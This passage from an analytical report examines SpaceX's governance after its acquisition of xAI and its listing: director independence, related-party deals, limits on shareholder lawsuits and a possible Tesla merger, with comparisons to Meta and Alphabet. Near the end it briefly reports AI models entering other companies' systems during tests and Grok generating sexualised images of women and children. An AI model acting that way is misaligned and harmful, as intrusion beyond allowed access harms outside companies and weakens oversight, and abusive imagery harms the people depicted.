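SpaceX hardly needed the first exemption, because most of its directors passed Nasdaq's independence test. But several had known Musk for years. Ira Ehrenpreis is also a director of Tesla, the carmaker Musk runs, and Steve Jurvetson was one until 2020. Luke Nosek and Musk were both co-founders of PayPal. Donald Harrison, a Google executive whom SpaceX also counted as independent, has since resigned, reportedly without disagreement (Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Board Member Donald Harrison Resigns After 11 Years Amid Reported* (2026)). Long experience of Musk's companies may make these directors better informed, but it also makes them less likely to oppose him.

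The most important remaining safeguard is the audit committee, on which Musk cannot sit. Its first two members were Jurvetson and Randy Glein, who chaired it. Glein, a venture capitalist, had attended SpaceX's board meetings as an observer since 2009. Musk has enough votes to remove either member.

SpaceX's financial controls were unfinished when the committee took on its role. The company told investors that it had found deficiencies in them, had not yet tested them to the standard of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and could not rule out a material weakness. At xAI, it was still introducing controls suited to a larger company. The first formal reports on SpaceX's controls are due in early 2028.

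SpaceX planned no board committee for AI safety. Oversight of its largest risks stays with the full board, which Musk chairs.

### Deals among one person's companies

SpaceX planned to adopt a new conflict-of-interest policy when it listed its shares. Under this policy, the audit committee must approve or reject most deals worth more than $120,000 between SpaceX and its directors, executives, large shareholders or their families. A committee member with an interest in a deal takes no part in the decision. The policy approves some kinds of transaction in advance, including executives' pay.

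Some very large deals came before the policy. An xAI subsidiary agreed to pay Valor, an investment firm run by SpaceX director Antonio Gracias, about $20.2 billion over the life of three leases for computing equipment. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, which totaled $1.9 billion in the first four months of 2026. SpaceX does not count Gracias as independent and has kept him off the audit committee, but he sits on the committee that handles executive pay and recommends new directors.

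xAI also bought $506 million of goods and services from Tesla in 2025. SpaceX and Tesla are working together on two further projects, Terafab and Macrohard, but had not settled the financial terms by June. SpaceX's charter leaves Musk free to compete with the company and to take business opportunities elsewhere.

The purchase of xAI, at a valuation of $250 billion, was much larger than any of these deals, and Musk was on both sides. A founder who owns 40% of a buyer and 60% of its target can gain when the buyer overpays. If the buyer pays $250 billion in cash for a target worth $200 billion, the founder receives 60% of the extra $50 billion, or $30 billion, and bears 40% of it, or $20 billion. He gains $10 billion, and the buyer's other shareholders lose $30 billion. Paying in shares would change the amounts but not who gains. These are not Musk's actual stakes, and SpaceX may have paid a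 fair price, but someone independent of him needed to check it.

SpaceX planned to set up its audit committee only at its listing, four months after it bought xAI. The audited accounts do not show whether the $250 billion price was fair, because under US accounting rules, when one person controls both companies, the buyer records the other company at its existing book value, whatever it paid. An auditor could therefore approve every figure without forming a view on the price.

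### What investors said SpaceX left out

Four days after the listing, SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, complained to the SEC that SpaceX's filing of 3 June had left out two facts about xAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Most of xAI's co-founders had left between February and late March, and Musk had written in March that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". SOC also found no sign that SpaceX had considered an impairment test, which checks whether assets have lost so much value that the company must write them down.

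SpaceX had warned investors that its AI business might suffer "leadership turnover" and "employee attrition", without saying in that warning that most of the founders had already left. The complaint about impairment is less certain. SpaceX does not carry xAI on its books at $250 billion, so any write-down would have started from a different figure, and SOC had not seen the company's internal analysis.

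An audit committee could have settled much of this before the listing by asking managers whether they had tested xAI's assets and why they had left out the departures, and by asking the outside auditor whether it agreed with them. But SpaceX's new committee was due to start work only after investors had received the filing. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the SEC to delay the listing over what she called "troubling gaps" in the company's books (Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks*), but SpaceX went public on 12 June anyway.

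### A possible merger with Tesla

SpaceX now has a chance to handle a similar conflict better. In October, SpaceX and Tesla confirmed that each had formed a special committee of directors to consider closer ties (Law360, *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*). Musk said a merger was not certain (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger*).

Glein and another SpaceX director, Roelof Botha, are negotiating with three Tesla directors over a deal that could be worth $3.5 trillion, and both committees have hired outside financial advisers. The companies consider all five free of direct financial conflicts, but all have long-standing ties to Musk. These details come from a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *特斯拉与SpaceX合并新进展，五名谈判董事曝光* (2026). Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a company ask a court at the start of such a deal to confirm that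 its committee members are independent. Anyone who later challenged that finding would need new facts.

Tesla's shareholders may be a stronger check than either committee because they could block a merger with SpaceX, whose outside shareholders have no such power. The merger would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, and the two companies had not agreed terms by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026). Musk owned about 20% of Tesla in November 2025, so he would need the holders of roughly another 30% to vote in favour.

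### How hard it is to sue SpaceX

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder can sometimes sue, but SpaceX has made this difficult. Its bylaws allow only holders of at least 3% of its shares to bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf. Delaware sets no minimum for an ordinary derivative suit. Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026) gives an offer price of $135, at which 3% of October's share total is worth about $55 billion.

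Besides Musk, Valor's funds could meet the 3% threshold alone if they still hold the roughly 500 million shares they had in May. But Valor's chief executive is a SpaceX director and leases equipment to xAI. Tully, using an earlier valuation, put the threshold at $45 billion and thought that probably only Musk could meet it alone. Other investors can combine their holdings to reach 3%, but this would take several very large institutions.

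Those who qualify must also overcome a presumption in Texas law that directors acted in good faith and on an informed basis. They must show that a director breached a duty through fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. The same protection covers directors who had a personal interest in a deal.

SpaceX's bylaws also restrict shareholders who sue over their own losses. Tully reported in May that all shareholder claims had to go to arbitration, a private hearing that replaces a court case. Under the June filing, disputes instead go first to the Texas Business Court, and to arbitration in Houston only if another court refuses to transfer the case to the Business Court. Claims under federal securities law seem most likely to end in arbitration, because many of them can be heard only in federal court.

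The ban on class actions in SpaceX's bylaws, which applies unless the company consents, probably matters more than the choice of forum. Suppose a false statement costs a million shareholders $2,000 each. Their combined loss of $2 billion would justify a serious lawsuit, but almost none of them would spend more than $2,000 on lawyers and arbitrators to recover their own loss. In March 2026, in a class action brought by investors, a federal jury in California found that Musk had violated securities law with two statements he made before buying Twitter. Musk is challenging the verdict.

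### The case against founder control, and for it

Three days before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors, whose members include public pension funds, asked SpaceX to change most of these arrangements. Its letter, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), called for one vote per share, or at least an end to the extra votes within seven years. The council also asked SpaceX to appoint an independent chair, or a lead director with a say over the board's agenda and information, and to drop the 3% threshold and compulsory arbitration.

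The council also objected to the timing of insiders' share sales. SpaceX let some insiders sell soon after its second-quarter results, well before the usual 180 days. Buyers can sue over a false registration statement only if they can trace their shares to it, and they can rarely do that once insiders' shares mix with those from the offering.

The council accepted that founder-led companies "can and do create substantial value" and did not doubt that SpaceX could raise money. SpaceX spends heavily on projects that may take many years to pay off, and shareholders worried about the next quarter might cancel them. Joseph Lucoski, a securities lawyer, called the company's governance "crazy" but told Tully that the offering would encourage investors to back smaller, innovative companies.

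As at Anthropic, founder control could also help safety, because no investor could dismiss Musk for holding back a dangerous model. But nobody could dismiss him for releasing one either, and his share awards give him a strong reason to grow the company. The awards depend on projects in space and market values of up to $7.5 trillion, but not on AI safety.

Some investors have little choice but to buy shares on these terms. Tech Times reported that funds tracking certain stock indexes had to buy SpaceX within ten trading days. A fund that must hold the shares cannot threaten to sell them if the company refuses to change.

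### What shareholders won at Meta and Alphabet

Meta and Alphabet have been publicly traded for many years and have well-established internal auditors and financial controls. These did not prevent costly compliance failures, and in 2025 the leaders of both companies settled shareholder lawsuits over their duty of oversight.

The Meta case concerned privacy. In 2012 Facebook (now Meta) agreed with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to protect users' data better. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica later obtained data on tens of millions of users, and in 2019 Facebook paid a $5 billion fine. Shareholders accused Zuckerberg and other directors of knowingly letting the company break the 2012 agreement, and sought about $8 billion. They also alleged that the directors had agreed to a larger fine to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability.

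The trial began in Delaware in July 2025 and ended in a settlement on its second day, before Zuckerberg testified. The amount, made public that November, was $190 million, less than 4% of the fine. The defendants included Reed Hastings, a former Facebook director who now sits on Anthropic's board. They denied wrongdoing, and because the case settled, the court did not rule on whether the board had failed.

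Alphabet's shareholders sued over its repeated antitrust problems and won promises rather than damages. Alphabet denied wrongdoing but agreed to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years and to create a board committee for risk and compliance, which its audit committee had previously handled. It also agreed to form two other groups, one of senior executives who would oversee regulatory issues and report to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and one of product managers and compliance specialists. Alphabet must keep the new structure for at least four years. The spending is a small burden, since $50 million a year is roughly Alphabet's revenue every 75 minutes in 2024. The separate board committee may matter more, because its members can give compliance their full attention.

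The FTC had already gone further at Meta with a 2019 order that required a privacy committee of independent directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove alone. An outside assessor reports to the committee and may not rely mainly on managers' statements. Zuckerberg must personally certify to the FTC that the company is complying, and a false certification could bring civil or criminal penalties. A regulator with similar powers over AI could require a safety committee on the same terms.

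Neither Meta nor Alphabet has announced a board committee devoted to AI safety, or one that, like OpenAI's, has explicit power to halt a release. Alphabet's new committee could still cover part of AI safety, because under California's SB 53 a breach of Google's safety framework could be a compliance failure as well as a technical one.

In 2026, both companies' models entered other companies' systems during tests, which gave the companies a reason to involve their directors. Neither has said publicly when its board heard about this, whether a committee investigated or whether directors ordered any changes, though all of this may have happened in private. A short statement of when the directors were told and what they decided would show whether the boards oversee such tests, and would reveal little sensitive security information.

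### The five questions

The audit committees at all three companies get good financial information because outside auditors report to them directly, but they have no comparable source on how AI models behave. The problem is worse at SpaceX because the executive who knows most also chairs the board. Outsiders drew attention to one of xAI's most serious failures, when Grok produced sexualised images of women and children. One group of researchers estimated that it produced about 3 million such images, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post (2026).

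An audit committee may reject a deal that involves a conflict of interest, but it has no general authority over training or releases. SpaceX's board cannot dismiss its chief executive. Meta's board can legally dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors. At Alphabet, neither founder is chief executive, so the directors could dismiss Pichai if Page and Brin supported them.

Directors at all three companies can be formally independent of management and still owe their seats to a founder. The members of Meta's privacy committee are the best protected, because the FTC's order limits Zuckerberg's power to remove them.

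All three companies could probably afford a delay. Meta and Alphabet earn large profits, and SpaceX had $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. But a director who tried to impose a delay against the founder's wishes could lose their seat before it had any effect.

Enforcement depends mainly on public authorities, which are not bound by shareholder votes or company bylaws. In 2018 the SEC sued Musk over posts about taking Tesla private. He settled without admitting the allegations, paid $20 million and had to step down as Tesla's chairman for three years. Several authorities are investigating images generated by Grok, and SpaceX warned investors that it could lose access to some markets as a result, as had happened before.
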